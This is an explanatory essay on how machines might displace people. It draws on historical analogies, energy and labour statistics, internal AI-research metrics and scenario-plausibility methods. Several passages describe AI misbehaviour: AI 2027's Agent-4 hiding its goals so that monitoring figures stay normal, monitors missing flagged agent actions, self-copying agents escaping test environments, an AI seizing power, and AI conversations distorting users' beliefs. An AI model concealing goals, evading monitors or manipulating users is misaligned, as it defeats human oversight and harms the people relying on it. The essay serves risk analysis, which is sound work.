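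Some people don't think the survival of humanity should be the main goal. Lovelock thought people should feel proud as well as sad about the end of the biological era, because they had prepared the way for the next stage of evolution. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* reviews a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The reviewer supports building superintelligence, and their favourite argument, which the book barely mentions, is about whether being replaced by something smarter would give humanity's death a meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares also hope that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, will eventually fill the stars, but they think rushing to build such minds now would be suicidal.

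The argument became much more public on 5 October 2026, when Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying, and Dean Ball of OpenAI read it the same way. Musk's wording leaves unclear what should happen to people after the handover. His intentions matter more than most people's because SpaceX has the FCC's permission for a million satellites and owns an AI company.

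Émile Torres also criticises *AI 2040*, a more recent scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote, in which people willingly hand all power to trustworthy AIs. Torres argues that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AI to take over, and that supporters of a handover haven't thought through how it would happen against most people's wishes. "Almost none" is probably an exaggeration, but the objection about consent doesn't depend on the exact number or on whether the machines would be kind.

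Someone could welcome machine minds and still want to keep the Earth for people and wild animals, since there is room for machines elsewhere. But developers' preferences will affect which machines they build. A developer who sees humanity as a stage that has served its purpose has less reason to spend years making sure that an AI, and every successor it designs, will protect people.

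## What do past displacements of animals and peoples show?

In a letter, Samuel Butler wrote that he expected machines to keep people as people keep horses. About sixty years later, American farmers began replacing their horses with tractors, and the fate of those horses is now a common warning to human workers. Writers on AI also compare people to the large animals that died out as humans spread around the world, and to Indigenous peoples who lost their land to colonists.

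### Horses

Engines at first created work for horses. Railways brought more goods to towns, and horses hauled them the rest of the way. The US census counted 10.4 million horses on farms in 1880 and 19.8 million in 1910. That growth was a poor guide to what followed. The number of horses kept off farms, mostly in towns, fell first, from 3.2 million in 1910 to 1.7 million in 1920.

The number of horses and mules on US farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the Department of Agriculture. The decline sped up, from about 3% a year before 1940 to 6% in the 1940s and 10% in the 1950s. Census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026) show that the number of tractors rose from 246,000 in 1920 to about 4.7 million in 1954, by which time they outnumbered horses and mules.

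Farmers switched from draft animals to tractors because tractors were faster and cheaper. A 1943 study in the South found that using a tractor instead of mules cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. The number of draft animals fell slowly at first, and farmers could achieve this by breeding fewer. Later they sold many for pet food. Slaughter for animal food equalled 6% of the decline in numbers in 1940 and 49% in 1956.

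Working animals lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms in the American South, where a tractor didn't pay for itself. But in 1956, two-thirds of the American farms that still used horses or mules worked them for fewer than ten days a year. The country has more than six million horses today, but most survive because people enjoy riding, racing or keeping them.

Farmers kept horses for the value of their work, and the same farmers decided whether to breed more and gained from buying tractors instead. People, unlike horses, have property, votes and unions, so their incomes need not disappear with their wages. But the comparison weakens the common reassurance that machines have always created new work for people, because machines also created new work for horses for decades before replacing them.

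### Large animals

*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that 46 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more have died out. The survivors are three species of elephant, four species of rhinoceros, two wild relatives of cattle, the hippopotamus and the giraffe. Few species of small animals or plants died out in the same period.

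| Region | When most losses happened | How severe they were |
|---|---|---|
| Africa and southern Asia | Over a long period, starting before modern humans | Moderate |
| Europe and northern Asia | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago | Severe, including mammoths and giant deer |
| Australia | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | Every land species of 50 kg or more |
| North and South America | From 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 years ago | Very severe, including all elephant relatives and ground sloths |
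| Madagascar | About 1,000 years ago | Total or nearly total |
| New Zealand | About 600 years ago | Total or nearly total |

Svenning and colleagues attribute the megafauna extinctions to people, because the extinctions happened at different times in different places and dozens of earlier climate swings caused no similar losses. Relatives of the elephant had lived in North America for 16 million years before they vanished. A 2014 analysis, *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, found a link to climate only in Eurasia. Some researchers still disagree. *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* describes the causes as unresolved and examines how hunting and a changing climate could have acted together.

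Hunters could have driven large mammals extinct without noticing. These animals breed slowly, and an elephant usually has one calf every four or five years, so a little hunting can push deaths above births. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that Australia's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. A population of a million would last about that long if it shrank by 0.1% a year, which is only 5% in fifty years. In New Zealand, where the birds had never been hunted by people, the giant moa disappeared within a century or two of people's arrival.

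Losses were lightest where animals had lived alongside early humans the longest, probably because they had adapted as the hunters improved. Slow progress in AI might similarly give institutions time to adjust. Other species survived because they were useful to people. Cattle are among the most numerous large mammals on Earth, although their wild ancestor is extinct. A few wild species have recovered because people now tolerate them. Europe has more than 160 times as many bison as in the early 1960s, and about 19 times as many wolves.

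The greatest difference between people facing AI and mammoths facing human hunters in America is that people decide which machines to build and can still refuse to build them. Mammoths did not design the hunters and could not agree to keep them out. People will keep this advantage only as long as they control what machines build next.

### Fewer wild animals and more of everything else

Surviving wild mammals now make up less than 6% of all mammals by weight. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023) puts livestock at about 630 million tonnes, people at 390 million, wild sea mammals at 40 million and wild land mammals at 20 million. Livestock therefore make up about 58% of the total and people 36%.

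The total mass of wild land mammals is disputed. Santini and two colleagues multiplied local animal densities by the size of each species' range and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) object that researchers tend to count animals where they are plentiful. They calculate that Santini's method implies there are 20 eastern grey kangaroos for every Australian. Even if the higher figure were right, wild species would still make up less than a tenth of total mammal mass.

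In 1850 wild mammals made up around half of the total mass of mammals, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025). The study behind this estimate finds that their mass has since fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Whales account for much of the loss. Industrial hunters killed them mainly in the mid-twentieth century, and their numbers have only partly recovered in the forty years since governments banned commercial whaling.

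A group's share can also shrink because other groups grow. Our World in Data estimates that land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total 100,000 years ago, and nearly all of them were wild. Today's total is almost nine times as large. The total weight of wild land mammals has fallen by about five-sixths, to 17% of the original total, but because there are so many more people and livestock, they make up only 2% of today's total. The older figures are rough, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people have trusted them too much. But wild mammals clearly declined both in total weight and as a share of all land mammals, which is something like absolute and relative disempowerment together.

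The mass of human-made objects has grown even faster. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, estimate that buildings, roads, machines and other objects in use began to outweigh all living things in 2020, give or take six years. Both weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes, not counting water. In 1900 human-made objects weighed only 3% as much as living things, and their mass has since doubled about every 20 years. This total is much smaller than the 30 trillion tonnes that Zalasiewicz and colleagues give for the technosphere, mainly because it leaves out farmland and other altered ground.

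The date of the crossing depends on what researchers count. Including demolished buildings and other waste moves it to 2013, while including the water in living things but leaving out waste moves it to 2037. Later studies have also revised the amount of material. Wiedenhofer, Streeck and colleagues (2024), in *From extraction to end‐uses and waste management*, find 1.093 trillion tonnes in 2016, which would put the crossing about four years earlier. Matitia (2022), in *Global end-use inventory of the anthropogenic mass*, added up objects item by item and found only about two-thirds of the usual total, with a wide margin of error. Treating her total as complete would put the crossing in the early 2030s, but her inventory doesn't include everything. A review of 32 studies described in REMASS's *Quantifying material stocks in long lived products* (2025) also found substantial disagreement.

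None of these dates marks a takeover of living space, because most human-made mass is concrete, gravel and brick, which come from rock, and the total mass of living things has changed much less than human-made mass over the past century. The larger loss of living mass began with farming. Since then, people have roughly halved the world's plant mass, from two trillion tonnes to one, but all their crops weigh only about 10 billion tonnes. Crops or solar panels can therefore displace forest that weighs far more than they do.

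### The microbes that changed the air

The most drastic change that one form of life has made to the planet began about 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen from cyanobacteria started to build up in air that had contained almost none. These microbes use sunlight to split water and give off oxygen as waste. They had probably been doing so for a long time, but iron in the sea and volcanic gases absorbed the oxygen until the supply outgrew what they could absorb. Estimates of how long the buildup took range from a few million years to about 200 million, depending on which rocks and what level of oxygen geologists use.

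Oxygen damages cells that have no defence against it, so many kinds of microbe may have died out in the Great Oxidation. Nobody knows how many, because microbes leave few fossils. Some survived in mud and deep water that oxygen did not reach, and their descendants now also live in animals' guts. Others, including the ancestors of animals, evolved defences and the ability to use oxygen to get more energy from food.

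The Great Oxidation supports one part of the argument for substrate-needs convergence by showing that waste can transform a planet without anyone intending it. It also shows that the damage can stay hidden while something else absorbs the waste. But it doesn't support the claim that older forms of life must all die. This is limited comfort for people, who can't survive in a patch of mud as a microbe can. They need breathable air and a supply of food, and they could not evolve new defences within a few centuries.

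### Peoples who lost their land

Colonisation is a closer parallel to AI displacing people, because the people who lost their land could negotiate, own property and go to court. Estimates of the 1492 population of what is now the United States range from about two million to more than five million. The 1900 census counted about 237,000 Native Americans. Diseases from Europe killed many Native people, and war, hunger and forced removal made the epidemics worse.

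Some Native nations in North America were protected for a time because colonial powers needed them. Around the Great Lakes, France and Britain wanted them as trading partners and allies, so both had to bargain with them. After the War of 1812, Britain largely withdrew its support, and American settlers wanted land more than trade. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land, but in 1838 soldiers drove the Cherokee out. Perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 people died.

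The United States also took land directly by law. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided land that tribes had held in common into individual plots, and the government opened much of the rest to settlers as "surplus". Many owners then lost their plots through sales, debts or unpaid taxes. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. People who held private shares in machine industry could also lose them through sales, debts or unpaid taxes.

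Some old promises to displaced peoples were eventually enforced. In treaties of the 1850s, tribes in what is now Washington State kept their right to fish. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that this entitled them to half of the fish that could safely be caught. The ruling came about 120 years after the treaties, and it could matter only because both the tribes and the salmon had survived. In the 2020 census, 9.7 million people identified as wholly or partly Native American, an increase from earlier censuses that came partly from people who had not identified that way before.

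Legal rights did little to protect Native nations while a stronger society had the power and the wish to ignore those rights, but they gave the survivors treaty claims that judges eventually enforced. Those judges were human and could be moved by an appeal to fairness, while machines might not be. However, people would enter any contest with machines as the side that writes and enforces the law, a position Native nations never held in American courts.

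### Which cases should count?

Anyone who wants to estimate odds from this history has to choose a reference class, the set of cases to count as similar. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that the same event belongs to many such classes, which can give very different odds. This difficulty is called the reference class problem.

The outcome in every row of the table is whether a species dies out. The last column uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that something will happen in the next case. If it has happened in s of n past cases, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The 100 inventions in the last row are an illustrative round number.

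| Reference class | Cases of extinction | Implied chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Australian land animals of 50 kg or more, after people arrived | All | Close to 100% |
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more, worldwide | 46 of 57 | 80% |
| Species that built machines more capable than themselves | 0 of 0 | 50% |
| Species that did farm work before tractors (horse, donkey and ox) | 0 of 3 | 20% |
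| Humanity, after each of 100 major inventions | 0 of 100 | 1% |

The odds also depend on whether we count extinctions or population declines. No species of farm animal in the fourth row died out, but the number of American horses and mules fell by 87%.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The narrowest class here has no cases, and its 50% is only what the rule gives before any evidence. The larger classes have problems too. The 46 extinctions of giant plant-eaters probably share one main cause, the spread of people, so they are much weaker evidence than 46 independent events would be. The clean record of past inventions is biased toward understating the risk, because if one of them had killed everybody, nobody would be left to count it.

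A past displacement is a good guide to an AI scenario only if the same causes are present in both. Australia's giant marsupials could not limit the number of hunters or influence what they did, whereas people can still do both with machines. That could change partway through a scenario. In *AI 2027*, officials could have stopped the project in the autumn of 2027, as governments have stopped other dangerous technologies, but by 2030 people can no longer limit the number of machines or influence what they do.

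## What can be measured today?

Governments, companies and researchers already publish figures relevant to these scenarios. Some measure the electricity that machines use, others jobs and pay, and a few newer ones how much work and judgement people hand over to AI. Most of the numbers are still small, so their rate of change is more informative than their size.

### Electricity, water and land

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, or 0.3% of the 20 terawatts that civilisation uses. Data centre use would have to double between eight and nine times to match today's total energy use, and about six more times to reach the planet's heat and land limits.

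Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built mainly for AI used 50% more, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Their use would then double in about five years, whereas in an industrial explosion all of industry might double every year. Shortages of chips and slow grid connections make it less likely that data centres' electricity use will grow much faster than this in the near term.

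Electricity use is a poor measure of how much AI does. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a 50% rise in electricity use in a year would have meant about 15 times as many tasks if the mix of tasks had stayed the same, but people have moved towards video, reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. Nobody has comprehensive statistics on how much people use AI.

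The total also includes ordinary computing, such as email, but excludes chip factories. Counting the heat lost at power stations could roughly double data centres' share of civilisation's energy use.

The water needed to cool data centres can be estimated from the heat they produce. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so cooling all the world's data centres this way would take about 700 billion litres a year. That is roughly 0.02% of the fresh water people withdraw from rivers, lakes and wells. Many data centres evaporate less, but the power stations that supply them also need water. The local effect can be much larger. A 100-megawatt data centre that relied on evaporation would lose about 3.5 million litres a day, as much as 25,000 people use at home.

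Land use is also small so far. Solar farms producing 10 watts per square metre would need to cover about 5,500 square kilometres to supply every data centre. That is roughly the size of Bali, or 0.004% of the Earth's land.

None of these figures shows whom the machines serve, because a data centre running AI that designs medicines could use as much power as one running AI that pursues its own goals. The IEA's projections also assume a fairly ordinary future. Its modelling suggests that extra economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, but the model covers productivity gains in existing work and leaves out factories that build more factories.

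### Jobs and pay

If machines replaced most workers, labour's share of income, now about 60% in the United States, would eventually fall. This measure covers the whole economy, but its movements are hard to interpret. The American share has declined slowly since about 2000, long before chatbots, and statisticians have to estimate how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work. In Restrepo's model the share falls towards zero while total wages hold up, so a fall would not prove that workers were getting poorer.

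Adoption figures change sooner but are less informative, because a company that drafts emails with AI may count as an adopter just like one that has automated its purchasing department. Data on the type of use are more informative. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface followed automation patterns, in which people hand over a task instead of working through it with the AI. On the Claude.ai website the figure was about 50%. These figures describe early adopters of one company's product, not business in general.

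The most detailed evidence on replacement comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They follow 3.5 to 5 million employees at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could help with, and track employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

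Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, so a count of layoffs would not have shown it. Base pay hardly diverged. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, which suggests that AI is a cause.

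Other researchers have proposed different causes. Google economists blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a gap of 18 percentage points remains between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Adjusting for education halves the gap to 9 points. It is unclear which figure is more accurate, because the pandemic may have harmed graduates' education, but AI may also be best at replacing what people learn from textbooks.

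Timing is another difficulty, because jobs exposed to AI boomed early in the pandemic, and 13 points of their roughly 30-point relative decline since then only reversed that boom. Lambert and Schindler, who use online professional profiles and job advertisements, find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to apply the same method to payroll records and still found a link to AI.

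National figures are the most serious challenge to the payroll findings. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the government's American Community Survey, where it could be zero. The payroll sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the country. But SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other studies that find similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

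Young workers at these firms have clearly fallen behind in employment, but it is unclear how much of that AI caused. Workers aged 22 to 25 are also less than a tenth of the sample, so even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be far from mass replacement. Steady pay is little evidence that wages will hold up, because wages in Korinek and Suh's baseline simulation rise slightly before they collapse.

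### How much AI research does AI do?

*AI 2027* starts with AI taking over AI research, and two leading companies now publish figures on this. Anthropic rates its research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

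OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives no comparable share, but it reports 3.1 working days of agent effort for every human working day in mid-August. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that agents produced. But cancelling a project takes only a few words, so this measure could miss a change in who sets the direction.

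Companies' reports about themselves need outside checks. Anthropic compiled its index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so the index may miss decisions that nobody wrote down. In February, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether its model could automate research, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

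METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. In informal polls, some employees thought AI let them work up to 12 times faster. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for experiments to run.

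Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts, saying the details could help others go faster.

Figures on supervision may matter more than AI's share of work. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. Each week, automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. The monitors blocked about one agent decision in 47,000, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether that rate is low because the agents behaved well or because the monitors missed things.

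According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. People therefore still direct much of the work, but the delay gives the company a reason to let agents continue without asking.

### What people hand over in conversation

Ordinary users also delegate decisions to AI, mostly in private. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

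The researchers consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly rated whether a conversation could disempower the user in this way. In a severe case, an AI might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might leave decisions in many areas of life to the AI.

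About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted action appeared in 0.018%. Some users, for example, sent personal messages that Claude had written and then regretted it. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

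Severe belief distortion is rare, which makes it hard to count. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but random ratings would do so at least half the time. Five false alarms in every 10,000 conversations would account for most of the severe cases. The study could also miss real cases because it looked at each conversation separately and because most users who acted on distorted beliefs kept believing them.

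In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, so this does not prove a rise among all users. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that training an AI to please users would not by itself fix the problem.

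The study by Sharma and colleagues measures something narrower than influence over society. They accept that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation. By that standard, a well-informed and contented resident of the safe zones in "Loss of control" could count as empowered while having no say in how machines run the planet.

### Which numbers would move first?

Different mechanisms would show up in different statistics, and some of the most useful ones are not yet in regular use. In Binder's model, for example, an automated economy makes more machine tools before it produces much more energy, so orders for robots and machine tools would give an earlier warning of an industrial explosion than electricity use. The table lists a possible early indicator for each mechanism and a harmless or unrelated reason it might change.

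| Mechanism | What would probably move first | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace workers | Hiring of young people into jobs that AI can automate | Interest rates, remote work or poorer education |
| The state stops needing its citizens | The share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and how often officials overrule AI | Tax reform, or better advice from AI |
| Machine industry outbids people for land | Farmland rents in sunny places with good grid connections | Property speculation |
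| Industrial explosion | The share of new robots and machine tools that goes to factories making more of them | An ordinary investment boom |
| An AI seizes power | The share of AI research that continues without human approval | Better automated checks |
| Machines evolve without human control | Self-copying agents that survive outside test environments | Criminals who keep the agents running |

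An AI that hid its goals, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, could leave all these figures looking normal until it acted. Records of human approval would not help much, because a committee that has stopped checking an AI's advice signs the same forms as one that checks the advice and agrees with it. Today's environmental statistics also could not show whether machines would spare forests once nobody could restrain them, because those statistics describe industry that people still control.

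No current measure shows whether people could take back decisions they have handed to AI. A government could start to find out by having each department work without AI for one week a year and recording which tasks its staff could no longer do.

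## What makes such a scenario plausible?

No current measurement can show whether machines will crowd people out, so readers have to judge the scenarios partly on their own merits. Researchers usually ask whether a scenario is plausible, but they mean different things by the word. In *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, Dahlman (2024) distinguishes twelve meanings in statements about legal evidence alone. *Understanding “plausibility”* (2019) reports that scenario builders have not agreed on a meaning either.

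### Possible, plausible, probable and desirable

A scenario is possible if nothing we know rules it out, but it is plausible only if some evidence supports it. For example, a secret robot factory under the Antarctic ice is possible, but nobody has any reason to think it exists. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, 2013) defines a scenario as sufficiently plausible if it has enough evidence to be "occurrable", meaning that it could actually happen. The paper develops a set of indications for judging this and illustrates them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. For a scenario about robot industry, the evidence might include factories that already run overnight without staff, or records of how fast industry has grown in wartime.

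A plausible event can still be improbable. A pandemic could plausibly start next year, because pandemics have started before, but in most years none does. Some scenario planners work only with plausibility and others insist on probabilities. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) proposes combining the two. For example, an analyst could choose plausible scenarios and then estimate probabilities for the few steps that have good evidence.

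Whether anyone wants a future does not affect how plausible it is. This applies to pleasant scenarios, such as the comfortable retirement Moravec imagines for humanity, and to horrible ones, such as the race ending of *AI 2027*.

Readers judge scenarios on more than evidence. *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!* (Schmidt-Scheele, 2020) points out that energy researchers widely assume a scenario must be plausible to be effective, but know little about how users decide whether it is. *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (Schmidt-Scheele, 2020) tests several hypotheses in an experiment and explains how people's judgements vary with the method behind a scenario. *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo* (Braunreiter, 2023) found that executives in the Swiss energy industry had many scenarios to choose from but often relied on a few, partly because they knew the publisher and its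 style of reporting, which defeats the purpose of considering many futures. A reader might similarly trust *AI 2027* because one of its authors worked at OpenAI, or dismiss it because it resembles a film.

One way to reduce this bias is to have specialists look for obstacles. Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* describes how researchers at Arizona State University did this for imaginary nanotechnology products, such as bionic eyes and a chip that feeds information into a resting brain. They asked scientists whether each product was technically possible and what might be a better way to achieve the same result. The scientists also suggested search terms, which a team at Georgia Tech used to look for related work in 4,700 publications. Finally, they listed the obstacles to each product and estimated when researchers might overcome them.

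Mining engineers and chip makers could draw up a similar list for a machine industry that needs no people. Selin's experience suggests that they would be hard to recruit, since most of the scientists who took part in that exercise already knew the research centre or had worked with science policy. The exercise also deliberately left out politics and economics, so it tested whether a product could exist, not how society would respond to it.

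### Checks from climate research

Climate researchers have more formal checks for scenarios from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy, land use and climate. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium defines three kinds. Historical vetting compares a scenario with what has already happened. Feasibility checks compare its next five years with announced projects and market forecasts, and its growth rates from 2035 onwards with general expectations about how fast technologies spread. Sustainability checks identify conflicts with environmental goals other than climate goals.

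Historical vetting would already exclude some AI scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" fails in its published form because it has progress stalling by late 2026, which did not happen. Critch's production web contains no dates or quantities to check. The IAMC scheme classes such scenarios as "insufficient reporting" instead of passing them.

*AI 2027* claims that special economic zones will produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Factories worldwide now install roughly half a million industrial robots a year, so production would have to grow about 24-fold in little more than two years, doubling roughly every six months. American aircraft makers took four years, from 1940 to 1944, to increase output about sixteenfold. Materials would be less of a problem, since the world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year and most robots weigh much less than a car. The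 claim would still deserve the IAMC's highest level of concern about feasibility.

An industrial explosion in which energy use doubled every year would be much faster than recent precedents. China's energy use grew by about 15% a year at its fastest in the early 2000s, a rate that would double it in five years. Solar capacity has grown faster, but it started from almost nothing and has still taken about three years to double.

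Such a warning does not prove that a scenario is impossible, and the IAMC doesn't treat it as proof. The historical growth rates come from economies that needed human workers, whereas these scenarios assume that machines have replaced them. Derbyshire (2025) warns in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that risk assessors who rely only on existing evidence pay too little attention to extreme and novel possibilities. A failed feasibility check is therefore most useful for showing which assumption a scenario depends on. Here that assumption is full automation, and evidence for it would make the scenarios' growth rates much more believable.

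Sustainability checks would raise concerns about almost every scenario in which machines take over the land. Those concerns would show that such a future is undesirable, but they would be irrelevant to whether it could happen.

### Why a detailed story convinces

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described what they called the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. They had tested it on professional forecasters and planners the year before. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high as the first group's.

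The invasion and the suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. The invasion made the story more convincing by giving a reason for the suspension. Long-range scenarios give many such reasons. The committee's 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* makes the loss of control easier to imagine, but a loss of control that follows such a vote cannot be more likely than a loss of control by any route.

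Detail can reasonably change a reader's mind if it reveals a mechanism they had overlooked. But the reader should then also raise their estimate for the general outcome, which is still at least as likely as the detailed version. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction. They accept that some stories about AI extinction contain more detail than the evidence supports, but they think such stories are useful for exploration if the writers make their assumptions clear.

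The failure-mode analysis describes one possible sequence in which six barriers fail and an AI with the wrong goals causes permanent harm. It gives no probabilities. The table uses two invented ones to show how quickly a chain of events becomes unlikely. Given that the earlier barriers have failed, each barrier has an 80% chance of failing in one column and a 50% chance in the other.

| Barrier | What its failure means | Chance of getting this far, at 0.8 each | Chance of getting this far, at 0.5 each |
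|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The AI does not follow its designers' intentions | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Evaluation | Tests miss the danger, or managers ignore the results | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Containment | The AI has access to systems where it can do great harm | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Governance | Companies and governments allow unsafe use | 0.41 | 0.063 |
| Intervention | Nobody stops the harm in time | 0.33 | 0.031 |
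| Preservation or recovery | People cannot keep or regain what they need for a future of their own | 0.26 | 0.016 |

Someone who finds every step quite likely should therefore give the whole sequence only about one chance in four, and someone who thinks each step could go either way should give it about one in 64. These estimates are far apart, although the two people might seem to disagree only mildly about any single step.

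### Too many steps and too few routes

The same arithmetic can make a real danger look negligible. Suppose a sceptic splits each of the six steps into two and gives all twelve an 80% chance. The total falls from 26% to about 7%. Each half-step would need a chance of about 89% to keep the total at 26%. Splitting a claim can reveal an unlikely step, but the estimate should not depend on how many steps a writer lists.

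Estimating each barrier's chance of failure separately and multiplying the results is also misleading, because barriers can fail for the same reason. For example, suppose developers are equally likely to be careless or careful, and each barrier has an 80% chance of failing if they are careless and a 20% chance if they are careful. Each barrier then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying gives a 1.6% chance that all six fail. The true figure is about 13%, because one careless developer can weaken them all. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise warn against treating safeguards as independent when they share institutions, infrastructure or technical assumptions.

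A chain may also be only one of several ways to reach the same outcome. If there were five independent routes, each with a 1.6% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 8%. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human misuse can cause catastrophe even if an AI follows its instructions perfectly, so that route doesn't require alignment to fail. Similarly, a system with no direct access to machinery can still cause harm if people act on its advice. Multiplying all the factors that might matter would miss such cases, because it treats every factor as necessary.

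Gradual disempowerment does not require a worldwide catastrophe, so Sienicki and Sienicki count it separately. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and that humanity would avoid permanent loss in 95% of such cases. Catastrophes would then contribute a 0.5% risk of permanent loss. If there were also a 2% chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.5%, and an analyst who studied only catastrophes would miss four-fifths of it.

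Their framework also shows why a good safeguard can make recovery look less likely. If the safeguard mainly prevented catastrophes from which people would have recovered, the remaining catastrophes would be worse on average, even though the total danger had fallen.

Researchers can study some of the steps now. They could test how often monitors detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often operators then stop it. If both succeeded 90% of the time, the danger would get through in 19% of cases. The results would apply only to the systems and conditions studied. Nobody can test permanence this way, because a society that has failed to recover after fifty years might recover later.

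### RAND tries to describe human extinction

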